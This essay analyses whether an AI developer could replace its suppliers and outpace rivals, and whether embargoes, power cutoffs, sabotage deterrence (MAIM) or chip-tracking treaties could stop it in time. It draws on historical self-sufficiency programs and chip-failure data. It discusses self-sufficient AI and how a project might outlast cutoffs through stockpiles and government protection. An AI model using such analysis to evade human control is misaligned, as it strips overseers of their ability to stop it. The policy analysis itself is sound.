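Binder starts with a whole national economy, which already has steelworks, machine shops, quarries and power plants. An AI developer that owns only data centers has almost none of these. In the fastest-growing mix in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, data centers make up 0.5 percent of output and robot factories 1.4 percent, while construction and machinery make up more than a third.

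In the two-industry example, a company with only data centers makes no machines, however much the data centers are worth, so it has to buy its first machines from someone else. Suppose it buys 100, puts them all in a factory, and pays a utility 25 new machines a year for electricity. It keeps 75 and grows by 75 percent a year, faster than the economy that builds its own power plants. If the utility doubles its price, the company's growth falls to 50 percent, the same as if it supplied its own electricity. Below that price, it grows faster by buying electricity, so a company that wants independence early has to accept slower growth. If the utility refuses to sell before the company has power plants, the factory stops.

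The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a situation close to the company's, in which investors pay a fixed amount each year into a robot-run sector that buys what it needs from outside and reinvests everything it makes. The sector matches the rest of the American economy in about five years if they put in 13 percent of US output a year, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 percent, or roughly $30 billion a year, which a leading developer could afford.

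The sector's capital after t years is

capital = (yearly spending ÷ g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

where g is the growth rate of the machines. The table uses this equation to show how long a company would need to reach $400 trillion, Davidson's figure for the whole world's capital, if everyone else stood still:

| The company's machines double every | Spending $100 billion a year | Spending $1 trillion a year |
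|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 13 years | 9 years |
| 8 months | 8 years | 6 years |
| 4 months | 4 years | 3 years |
| 1 month | 15 months | 12 months |

At the speeds Binder calculates, a lead of six months or a year over other AI developers would be far too short. Everyone else would start building robots too, probably with much more industry to begin with.

Monthly doubling would change that, but construction delays make it very hard to reach. If machines produce their own value every year, their number doubles in about 8 months when new ones start work immediately, and in about 15 months when new ones take a year to start. With that one-year delay, making the machines ten times as productive only shortens the doubling time to about 5 months. Even with a one-month delay, they would have to produce their own value every three weeks to double every month.

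Input–output tables can also hide chokepoints. Binder models a closed economy, so he treats a Dutch EUV machine as something American factories could make. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that leading-edge chips could well be the main bottleneck, because money may not be enough to double such a complicated industry every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that chipmakers could make up for long lead times by expanding more. But he had not looked into it in detail and conceded that his data might hide the problem inside a larger category. Another commenter suggested that older chips would be much easier to scale up. Those might be good enough for many factory machines, but not for a developer that wants to train better models.

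### Cotra's milestones

A project could replace its outside suppliers and still hire people to run its own mines and fabs. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra sets a stricter standard in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She counts AI as self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into wafers and then chips, and put up buildings to house the chips. In January 2026, Cotra thought such AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

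She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. In her view, regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks might delay them by a couple of years, but not much more.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation:

| Level | Test | Cotra's guess for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without humans, work continues at some pace, however slow | Within a couple of years, or possibly already |
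| Parity | Removing the AIs would slow work more than removing the humans | About two years after that |
| Supremacy | Removing the humans would speed work up | Within another year |

Cotra applies the same levels to AI production, meaning everything from mines and power plants to finished chips, which makes six milestones. Production adequacy is roughly the same as self-sufficiency. She expects research to reach supremacy first and to produce AI that picks up physical skills from far less data. After that, she thinks, production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. That would still be a lot of work, given how long fabs and power plants take to build.

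### Hands, repairs and numbers

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate that ten-year forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee is pessimistic partly because he has watched simpler machines spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well and seemed to need no major breakthrough, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere.

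Lee has two main doubts about humanoid robots, and the first is their hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and human hands are full of touch sensors. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. There is good evidence for her view. Binder notes that amputees have farmed and welded with simple metal hooks that have no sense of touch, and that people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

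Lee's second doubt, about repairs, is harder to answer. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working day and night, doing the job of someone paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. But Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. The robot would have done about $5,000 worth of work by then, so if each repair cost more than that, it would never pay for itself.

Current robots have not settled the question. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to get its full-size Optimus down to $20,000. The best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Cotra puts production at thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year and agrees that they are "not very useful right now". Lee points out that in most jobs a simpler robot can do 90 percent of the task more cheaply if a person brings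 it the parts.

If companies make 10,000 humanoids this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after about 13 and a billion after about 17. Lee thinks a self-sufficient AI would need 100 million to a billion robots and that getting there from a good prototype would take 10 to 20 years, which fits this arithmetic. Cotra speaks of millions of robots, which fits her figure of ten years. Much of their disagreement about scale is therefore about how many robots are needed and whether the doubling has begun, since Lee does not think a good enough prototype exists yet.

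Production of humanoid robots could grow faster than established kinds of robots have. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Epoch AI considered 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surged. Going from 10,000 a year to even 5 million would take about nine doublings. Established kinds of robots have doubled every 10 to 16 months, and at that pace nine doublings would take 7.5 to 12 years.

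Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots. A superintelligent system could direct laboratory work and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, much like Forethought's third stage. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might take decades.

### What only the technicians know

Lee asks what would happen if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learned it by doing and never wrote it down.

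Cotra suggests two ways AI could learn these tasks. Companies could train it on them before it has to do them alone, since automating a fab worker's job is profitable when chips are scarce. Or the AI could be clever enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would speed up fabs very much, because he expects they have already automated most routine work and keep people mainly to fix things.

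TSMC needed Taiwanese technicians in Arizona, which supports Lee's point about how much the people matter. It also shows that experienced staff can bring their knowledge to a new site within a few years. An AI project would have trouble getting that knowledge without TSMC's cooperation. It could instead learn by trial and error, but this would be slow because each full trial takes months.

### A small human workforce

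Cotra considers some weaker milestones more useful for policy than full self-sufficiency. In one of them, AI has all the expertise and people supply only manual labor, wearing cameras and earpieces while the AI tells them what to do. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough to sustain a population of AIs, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work.

Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people would put up with it. But he thought this would take tens of millions of people. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine gets stuck. Even if robots did 99 percent of each job, the remaining 1 percent would be spread across the world.

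The number of people needed matters greatly to a project trying to replace its suppliers. Terafab already plans to employ about 3,000 people in its first phase, and a rich developer could hire several times as many. It could not easily hire tens of millions, most of whom work for other companies and live under governments with their own interests. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to go through the supply chain step by step, count these people, and track how quickly the number falls.

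## What past attempts at industrial self-sufficiency achieved

Governments and companies have often tried to make things they used to buy, though nobody has yet replaced a supply chain with robots. They had to find a process, build plants and train workers, as an AI project would.

| Case | Supply at risk | Replacement | Time and cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914–1918 | Chilean nitrate | Nitrogen from the air | 5 months to BASF's first nitric acid, almost 4 years to peak output | Too little fertilizer for farms |
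| United States, 1942–1945 | Southeast Asian rubber | Rubber from alcohol and oil | About 2 years to large-scale output, $2.2 billion | Natural rubber for blending |
| Germany, 1936–1944 | Imported oil and rubber | Fuel and rubber from coal | 5 years to raise synthetic fuel output from 10 to 36 million barrels | Romanian oil |
| East Germany, 1977–1989 | Western chips | Copies and its own designs | 11 years to a 1-megabit memory chip | Western designs and machines |
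| Japan, 1941 | American oil | Captured oil fields | Over 4 months from embargo to attack | Tankers to bring the oil home |
| Ford's River Rouge works, from 1917 | Steel, glass and parts | Its own mills and mines | About 10 years | Thousands of suppliers |
| Ford's Brazilian plantations, 1928–1945 | Asian rubber | Its own trees | 17 years, $20 million | Nearly all its rubber |
| SpaceX, 2002–2010 | Affordable rocket parts | Its own engines and structures | 8 years, about $390 million | Materials, electronics, launch sites |

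### German nitrate

Explosives require nitric acid, which German companies made mostly from Chilean sodium nitrate before the First World War. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, cites a newspaper account that Chile supplied 116,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen that Germany used in 1913, mainly on farms. In December 1914, the British navy defeated a German squadron near the Falkland Islands and ended direct shipments from Chile.

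By then the chemical company BASF had done most of the research it needed. In July 1909, Fritz Haber had shown its staff a device less than a meter high that combined nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia under high pressure. BASF ran more than 2,000 tests to find a cheap catalyst. It also had to redesign the reactor, because hot hydrogen made the steel brittle and the tubes burst. Its first plant, at Oppau, opened in September 1913 and made 20 tons of ammonia a day.

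BASF still had to turn ammonia into nitric acid on a large scale, which it managed in May 1915. A second plant, at Leuna, shipped its first ammonia 11 months after construction began. By the end of the war, the two plants were making 650 tons of ammonia a day. A year's output at that rate would contain about 195,000 tons of nitrogen, far more than Germany had bought from Chile.

An older process, which heated calcium carbide in nitrogen to make cyanamide, was just as important for the war. It used a lot of electricity but was already well established, and German output grew about twentyfold. In 1918 the chemical company Hoechst, which relied heavily on cyanamide, made 375 tons of nitric acid a day, while BASF made 140.

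Bastias Saavedra, in *Nitrate*, repeats a claim that without synthetic nitrogen, Germany would have lost the First World War by 1915 because of a munitions shortage. But explosives took nitrogen that farmers needed, and nitrate use in German agriculture halved, according to Farmers Weekly's *Agriculture was fundamental to victory in WW1*. Kramer's *Naval Blockade of Germany* puts the number of German civilians who died of diseases related to hunger and malnutrition at between 478,500 and 800,000. Historians disagree about how much of this hunger the naval blockade caused. Broadberry and Vonyó, in *Blockading Britain and Germany During World War 1*, attribute at most about a quarter of the fall in food consumption to the blockade and most of the rest to excessive mobilization, which wrecked domestic farm production.

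### American rubber

By April 1942, Japanese conquests in Southeast Asia had cut the United States off from 97 percent of its natural rubber, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). As in Germany, the chemistry of a substitute was already known. The German company I.G. Farben had developed a general-purpose synthetic rubber, and Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights to it through a patent exchange. Of its two main ingredients, styrene was already on the market, but butadiene had no commercial use, so hardly anyone had experience making it.

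The basic design of the U.S. synthetic rubber program was ready in November 1940. Jesse Jones, who ran the government's lending agencies, canceled it three months later because he did not want to waste money on "expensive plants". When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nobody had started building a butadiene plant, and the first one was not finished until April 1943. Production of the main synthetic rubber rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center.

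Standard Oil had wanted to make all the butadiene from oil, using an untested process. The government later added plants that made it from alcohol, which could come from surplus grain. These plants were simpler to build and produced about three quarters of the butadiene made through June 1944. Field doubts that the Normandy landings could have gone ahead that month without them.

Even in 1944, manufacturers had to blend natural rubber into almost every product, and airplane tires could contain no synthetic rubber. The country's stock of natural rubber fell from a peak of 634,152 long tons in April 1942 to 93,650 at the end of 1944. Officials forecast that an invasion of Japan would exhaust the stock in 1946.

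American Affairs presents the wartime synthetic rubber program as a model for building supply chains quickly today. Field rejects the common view that the program was a miracle. He calculates that buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost $780 million, compared with $2.16 billion to build and run the synthetic plants. This assumes that the government could have bought another 1.34 million long tons without raising the price much. Jones argued after the war that growers would have held back supplies in the hope of higher prices. Field replies persuasively that growers had plenty of spare capacity and feared competition from synthetic rubber, but this does not show that the price would have stayed the same.

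### German fuel and rubber

In 1936, Hitler ordered Germany to finish developing its motor fuel production within 18 months, according to a Nuremberg trial record in the Mazal Library. Germany had a lot of coal but very little oil. *The role of synthetic fuel in World War II Germany* (Becker, 1981) reports that 28 million of the 44 million barrels of oil Germany used in 1938 came from overseas. The main alternative to imports was hydrogenation, which turns coal into liquid fuel by adding hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. German companies had thoroughly tested the process by 1933.

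A German plan of October 1936 set a target of 36 million barrels of fuel a year by October 1938. Synthetic output was only about 10 million barrels in 1938 and did not reach 36 million until 1943. In 1938, Hermann Göring raised the target to almost 88 million barrels, but planners soon cut it to 68 million because there was not enough steel. Fuel plants competed with weapons for materials, and in 1942 the armaments minister Albert Speer cut back construction of plants that would take years to open.

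Becker calculates that synthetic fuel made up more than half of the German supply in 1943. *German Developments in the Production of Synthetic Liquid Fuels*, which draws on an Allied investigation, puts the share at 29 percent at the peak in late 1943 and early 1944, with another 9 percent from coal tar and light oil. Becker's figures are 36 million barrels out of 71 million, while the investigators' shares add up to about 38 million out of 100 million, so the two accounts differ mainly on how much oil Germany got from other sources. The investigators attributed half of their total to Romania and Hungary.

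The shortfall also influenced the war. In May 1941, the German High Command calculated that the military needed 7.25 million barrels a month but that imports and home production supplied 5.35 million. Becker considers Germany's wish for Soviet oil one of the main reasons it invaded the Soviet Union that June. German troops captured the Maikop oil field in August 1942, but Soviet forces had wrecked it, and the Germans left five months later without obtaining any Caucasian oil.

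Germany had also replaced distant suppliers with a few large plants that bombers could reach. According to Speer, air raids in May and June 1944 cut aviation fuel production by 90 percent.

Germany's attempt to replace imported rubber was more successful. According to Schmider (2021), in *Facing the Same Dilemma*, I.G. Farben was making synthetic rubber in large quantities by 1939, which left Germany less dependent on imports than the United States was. Streb, in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?*, finds that I.G. Farben, which sold at fixed prices, improved its efficiency more than the American companies did. The US government reimbursed those companies' costs, so they had less reason to reduce them.

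### Copying Western microchips

In 1977, a report to East Germany's ruling party warned that the country was as much as nine years behind the world leaders in microelectronics, according to Marotz (2021). Western export controls kept it from buying chipmaking equipment openly. The state turned to industrial espionage and heavy investment. Between 1986 and 1990, about 7 percent of the country's industrial investment went into microelectronics, according to *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*.

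East Germany's program produced working chips. In 1980, a state company introduced a copy of an American processor, the Zilog Z80, four years after the original. In September 1988, engineers presented the party leadership with the 1-megabit memory chip it had ordered two years earlier. But Western companies were already developing 4-megabit chips, and the East German chip cost much more than its Western equivalent.

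Memory chips quadrupled in capacity about every three years in this period, so a nine-year lag meant chips with a sixty-fourth of the capacity. By 1988, East Germany had perhaps narrowed the gap to one generation, but only for a sample, and it still had to make the chips cheaply in large numbers. The Soviet Union had similar trouble. The historian Chris Miller writes in *Chip War* (2022) that the CIA found that Soviet copies of American processors were consistently about five years behind.

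East German computers could not keep up with Western ones but still sold well in other communist countries, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Robotron Computer (1970)*.

### Japan's choice in 1941

Japan imported more than 90 percent of its oil, according to CIMSEC, and its attempt to make fuel from coal failed. Before its oil embargo, the United States kept selling Japan oil partly because officials expected a cutoff to provoke a Japanese attack on British or Dutch colonies in Asia, according to a 1941 State Department document.

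In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and oil shipments stopped. He may not have meant to stop them all. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* attributes the full embargo to the State Department official Dean Acheson and suggests that Roosevelt let it stand to avoid looking like an appeaser.

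Japan had about 54 million barrels of oil in storage and was using 32 million a year, so its stock would have lasted about 20 months in peacetime and less in a major war. Every month of waiting left the navy with less fuel. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and then seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, along with the rubber plantations that had supplied the United States.

### Ford and SpaceX

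Henry Ford came close to making a car from raw materials within one company. His River Rouge works near Detroit, built mostly between 1917 and 1928, had its own steel mill, glass plant and power station, and his company also owned mines, forests and ships. More than 100,000 people worked at the Rouge at its peak, but the company still bought from thousands of suppliers. Its factories were so specialized for the Model T that it had to stop production for about six months in 1927 to switch to a new model, and Chevrolet took the lead in sales.

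Ford also wanted his own rubber, because a British cartel had pushed up prices in the 1920s. In 1928 he began clearing land in the Brazilian Amazon for a plantation called Fordlandia, but a leaf blight killed the trees. He started again at a second site, and The Henry Ford's *Ford Rubber Plantations in Brazil* reports that the two sites had more than 3.6 million trees by 1941. Output reached only 750 tons of latex against a goal of 38,000, according to Atlas Obscura. The company sold both sites to Brazil in 1945 at a loss of about $20 million. The tire maker Harvey Firestone grew his own rubber in Liberia. His plantation was still operating almost a century later, but during World War II it never supplied more than about 2 percent of American consumption.

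SpaceX integrated more selectively. It makes its own engines, rocket bodies and much of its flight electronics, partly because suppliers charged so much. NASA found that the company had spent about $390 million developing its first two rockets, including the Falcon 9, which first flew in 2010. The Falcon 9 alone would have cost $1.7 billion or more according to NASA's own cost model. But SpaceX still buys metals and computer chips and launches from government sites, and much of its early money came from NASA. It chose to make the parts where it could save the most, and nobody was trying to cut off its supply of the rest.

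### How far the comparison with AI holds

The chemical programs that worked started with a process that someone had already demonstrated. Each made a single kind of material, which did not have to improve every year to remain useful. Ammonia from Oppau was as good as ammonia from anywhere else. German aviation fuel was a partial exception. American refiners learned to make large quantities of 100-octane gasoline in 1935, and according to Becker, the German air force never had fuel as good.

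Leading-edge chips are much more like the East German case, because they require thousands of specialized inputs and improve quickly. China's present chip program has the same difficulty. But falling behind the newest chips matters less to a project whose software is far ahead of everyone else's. If today's chips were good enough for its purposes, the project could work on making only those while its rivals bought newer ones. This would be an advantage over East Germany, although the project would still have to learn how to make today's chips.

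Automated research would help most with the kind of work BASF did between 1909 and 1913. AI might have predicted which catalysts were worth testing or found the cause of the burst tubes sooner. It would have helped much less at Leuna, where BASF already had a working process and still took 11 months to build a plant and ship its first product. Building plants faster would have required more labor or machines, and more steel.

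Some of the worst delays came from decisions rather than research. The United States lost more than a year because Jones did not believe the danger justified the cost. An AI project with good forecasts and one person in charge could start replacing its suppliers before anyone threatened to cut it off. It could also stockpile chips, as Field thinks the United States should have done with rubber, but chips become outdated much faster than stored rubber deteriorates.

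Governments also had powers that a company lacks. The United States rationed gasoline and imposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour to save tires, and Germany guaranteed I.G. Farben a minimum price for synthetic fuel. An AI developer could get this kind of help from a government, but it would then depend on that government.

The biggest difference is that armies use up oil, explosives and tires, whereas an AI project's existing chips keep running under an embargo. Japan's leaders knew roughly when their oil would run out, while an AI project would mainly have to worry about how quickly its rivals were adding chips. It would therefore have more time than Japan had to develop a replacement, and less reason to do something desperate at once.

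## Whether cutting off supplies would stop a project in time

An embargo on chips stops a flow and leaves a project with the stock it already has. To stop a project that is already running, someone has to act on its stock, by cutting the power, locking it out of rented data centers or damaging its hardware. These measures take effect at very different speeds:

| Supply | When the project feels the loss | Who can withhold it |
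|---|---|---|
| Electricity | At once, or within days if the site has backup fuel | Utilities, landlords, home government |
| Rented compute | Hours if the provider locks the accounts, 90 days if SpaceX gives notice under its contract with Anthropic | Cloud providers, home government |
| Spare parts and repairs | Months | Server and chip makers, their governments |
| New chips | One to three years | Nvidia, TSMC, memory makers, their governments |
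| New EUV machines | Several years | ASML, the Dutch government |

A chip embargo would not stop growth right away. At the end of 2025, installing the chips that had been sold but were not yet running would have increased the world's working stock by 25 to 67 percent.

The country where the project runs its chips controls most of the fastest measures. The Dutch government, for example, can stop ASML's exports but can't switch off a data center in Texas.

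### How long chips last without repairs

If AI chips wore out quickly, an embargo would also shrink the project's existing stock. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces that claim to an anonymous investor's post, which seems to quote a paid interview. He points out that people who give such interviews have a reason to sound more certain than they are.

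Large training runs provide better evidence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, and attributes about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Shilov calculates from these figures that about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year.

But many failures are temporary. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 chips for a year and recorded 58 incidents. Restarts and resets fixed 50 of them. The other eight required a new part, which was an AI chip in only one case and an ordinary processor or network card in the rest. A current data center might do worse, because the team had weeded out weak chips beforehand and newer chips use more power.

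Some operators have reported much higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites rates of 2 to 5 percent a month for hardware at IBM, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. Without repairs, a cluster with those rates would lose between a fifth and almost half of its hardware in a year. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips, found that the outside supplier's servicing schedule was the main limit on how quickly failed machines returned to use. Refusing repairs could therefore do more damage than refusing new chips, at least in the first year.

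The longest record of chip lifetimes comes from the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its assumption that 30 percent of compute wears out each year on Titan's chips, which lasted about 2.8 years on average. Goedecke finds that over 95 percent of Titan's best-cooled chips survived three years. Replacements installed in 2017 also lasted longer than the originals, so cooling and a weak early batch probably explain much of the difference.

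Software can reduce the computing time lost to failures. Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes in a training run on 100,000 chips. If the whole run stopped for ten minutes each time, the chips would do useful work only 44 percent of the time. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) raised this to 80 percent by restarting only the affected group of chips.

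Companies also retire chips that still work. Hyperscalers write off their chips over five or six years, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks even that is too long, because old chips stop earning enough to cover their costs. A project under embargo would keep them running anyway, though they would be slower and use more electricity for the same work. In one test by Cao and colleagues, eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips processed about 25 times as much text as 128 older V100s.

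### Falling behind with the same chips

The main effect of a chip embargo is that everyone else keeps growing. The world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a lab gets no new chips while its rivals grow at that rate,

relative compute after t years = ((1 − yearly losses) ÷ rivals' yearly growth)^t

| Chips the lab loses each year | Relative compute after one year | After two years |
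|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 15% |
| 9% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 27% | 7% |

Even at the highest failure rate in the table, rivals' growth accounts for most of the decline. If rivals quadrupled their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2025, a lab that lost no chips would still fall to 25 percent after one year and 6 percent after two.

Newer chips are also better at running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the year when compute grew 2.6-fold. By that measure, the lab's share would fall to 22 percent of its starting level after one year and 5 percent after two.

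Better software could make up for this. If its rivals' algorithms improved tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress, the lab's would have to improve 26-fold a year to keep pace. The lab's efficiency would have to double every 2.6 months instead of every 3.6, which is about 40 percent faster. A lab with ordinary researchers would struggle to do this, especially since its rivals could use their extra chips for experiments.

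A lab in the middle of a software explosion could easily stay ahead of those rivals during an embargo. If its software efficiency doubled every month, its lead in effective compute would grow about 160-fold in the first year.

An embargo that began only after the explosion might take a very long time to work. If everyone's software then improved at the same rate, rivals whose compute grew 2.6-fold a year would need 2.4 years to close a tenfold gap in effective compute and more than 14 years to close a millionfold gap. Davidson estimates that a six-month lag in a very fast explosion would produce a millionfold gap. Rivals could catch up sooner by stealing or rediscovering the leader's methods.

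### Noticing, agreeing and acting

Suppliers and governments can use a project's dependence only if they notice the danger, get the necessary people to agree, have the authority to act, and do so before the project has substitutes. Each of them is in a different position:

| | Foreign government | Home government | Private supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Relies on spies and published results | Can demand tests and reports | Sees orders and power use, but rarely research |
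| Agreeing | Needs other supplier countries unless it controls a monopolist | Needs its own agencies to cooperate | Needs competitors who will not take over the sale |
| Authority | Its own exports | Power, buildings and the company itself | Its contract |
| Acting before substitutes exist | Must start a year or more ahead | Can wait until the danger is fairly clear | Must act before the project finds another seller |

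The hardest part may be noticing a project's progress in time, because better algorithms don't change how a data center looks from outside. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A project can advance in many small steps, none of which seems to justify a crisis. The project's home government has better access but may still depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

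The number of parties that must cooperate depends on which supply is being cut off. ASML can stop sales of EUV machines by itself. Cutting off high-bandwidth memory would require SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all to stop selling it, and cutting off power would require the cooperation of a utility or landlord at every major site. A ban on EUV exports is the easiest measure for a foreign government to organize, but it would also take the longest to work.

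Suppose that, from the start of January, a project's software doubles in efficiency every month. Foreign governments notice in April and agree on a chip embargo in July, and the project installs the last of its delivered chips at the end of September. By the end of December, three months without new chips have reduced its relative compute by only about a fifth, while its software has become about 4,000 times as efficient. If the home government had cut the power in July, the project would have stopped that day, with software about 64 times as efficient as at the start.

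A project that lost its chip supply could not quickly build a substitute. A new fab would take at least two years even if the project could buy the machines, so losing access early would be a serious problem unless the project's software began improving very rapidly.

### When sanctions succeed

Governments have long withheld goods to change one another's behavior, and political scientists disagree about how often it works. The best-known study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, judged 34 percent of 204 attempts at least partly successful. The rate was 51 percent when the goal was a modest policy change and about 30 percent when it was regime change. Robert Pape had examined the 40 successes listed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought military force had decided 18 of the others.

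If these results carry over to AI, a supplier country might persuade a project to accept inspections but would be much less likely to make it give up superintelligence. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that a target concedes less when it expects more conflict with the country sanctioning it, because each concession weakens it for the next dispute. A project that believes it is in a race for dominance would think this way. By Drezner's argument, pressure is more likely to work on the sanctioning country's allies, who worry less about being exploited later.

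Hufbauer and colleagues also advised governments to impose sanctions in full at the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find other suppliers. Their advice applies especially well to chips, since a project could respond to a mild restriction by ordering as many chips as possible.

Success rates understate what withholding chips can do, though. Most of these sanctions aimed to change a government's mind, whereas a chip embargo limits what a project can build even if the project makes no concessions. American export controls have left Chinese AI developers with much less compute, although China has not been persuaded to stop developing AI.

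### Pressure on those who would cut supplies

Cutting off a project also hurts people who rely on it, and they may try to stop it, as the Anthropic customer who sued over the June 2026 order did. Armed forces could have more influence than customers. The Pentagon could risk its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 partly because other companies offered comparable models. If one project were far ahead, generals who planned operations with its AI would probably resist any interruption, and they would have a strong argument if a foreign rival were catching up.

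Suppliers could lose money by cutting off a project. SpaceX would give up $15 billion a year by taking back the data center it rents to Anthropic, unless it found another tenant. If a cut-off bankrupted Anthropic, Broadcom would lose a customer and have to pay out on its loan guarantees.

A project can stockpile enough spare chips to replace failures fairly cheaply, but stockpiling enough to keep up with rivals is far more expensive. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projects that a large system needs 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to absorb failures. A project that lost 9 percent of its chips a year would need spares equal to about a quarter of its stock to get through three years. To match rivals' 2.6-fold annual growth, it would have to buy 1.6 times its entire stock in advance for one year, and almost six times for two years.

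The project's home government may also protect it. If the Netherlands stopped EUV sales to chipmakers that served an American project, the United States could threaten to withhold the American-made light sources that ASML uses in its EUV machines. Both countries' chip industries would suffer, but the United States might accept that if it thought the project would soon give it a decisive military advantage.

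### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A foreign government that finds an embargo too slow could attack the data centers instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten to do this if a rival seems close to superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could start by secretly degrading a rival's training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. If every state expects this, each has a reason not to race ahead.

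Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, consider fully autonomous AI research a suitable trigger. They note that leading data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware "for months or years." They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic.

Sabotage and embargoes would work better together. A strike on a data center would destroy some of the project's chips, and an embargo would then matter immediately because the project would need replacements. Without an embargo, a rich project might replace its losses fairly quickly. But a strike does not erase algorithms or copies of the model stored elsewhere, so the project could resume its research on its remaining chips.

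Critics doubt that the threat would be as reliable as nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable and a retaliatory strike very likely to succeed, while nobody knows whether sabotage would stop an AI project. China might also decide that the risk of nuclear war from attacking American data centers was worse than the risk of American dominance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) objects that once one side gets AGI, the other would be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards. This answers the objection, but it makes early warning even more important.

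Analysts disagree about how much time rivals would have to respond. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the process at months to years. If governments cannot tell in advance which estimate is right, they would need to set the trigger for action well before research is fully automated, when the danger is harder to prove.

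Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage, and the cost of guarding against it, would at least slow the project down. That is a reasonable case for using sabotage to delay a project, but it implies that the threat of sabotage alone may not deter a determined state.

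The arrangement also might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence more promising than racing, but warns that projects may learn to resist spies and hackers, which would leave missile strikes as the only threat. Any false alarm could then start a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's project.

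### Treaties that track chips

An international agreement could let governments control existing chips without attacking them. In November 2025, MIRI proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. Countries would register their AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth the size of the largest runs Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to complete such a run.

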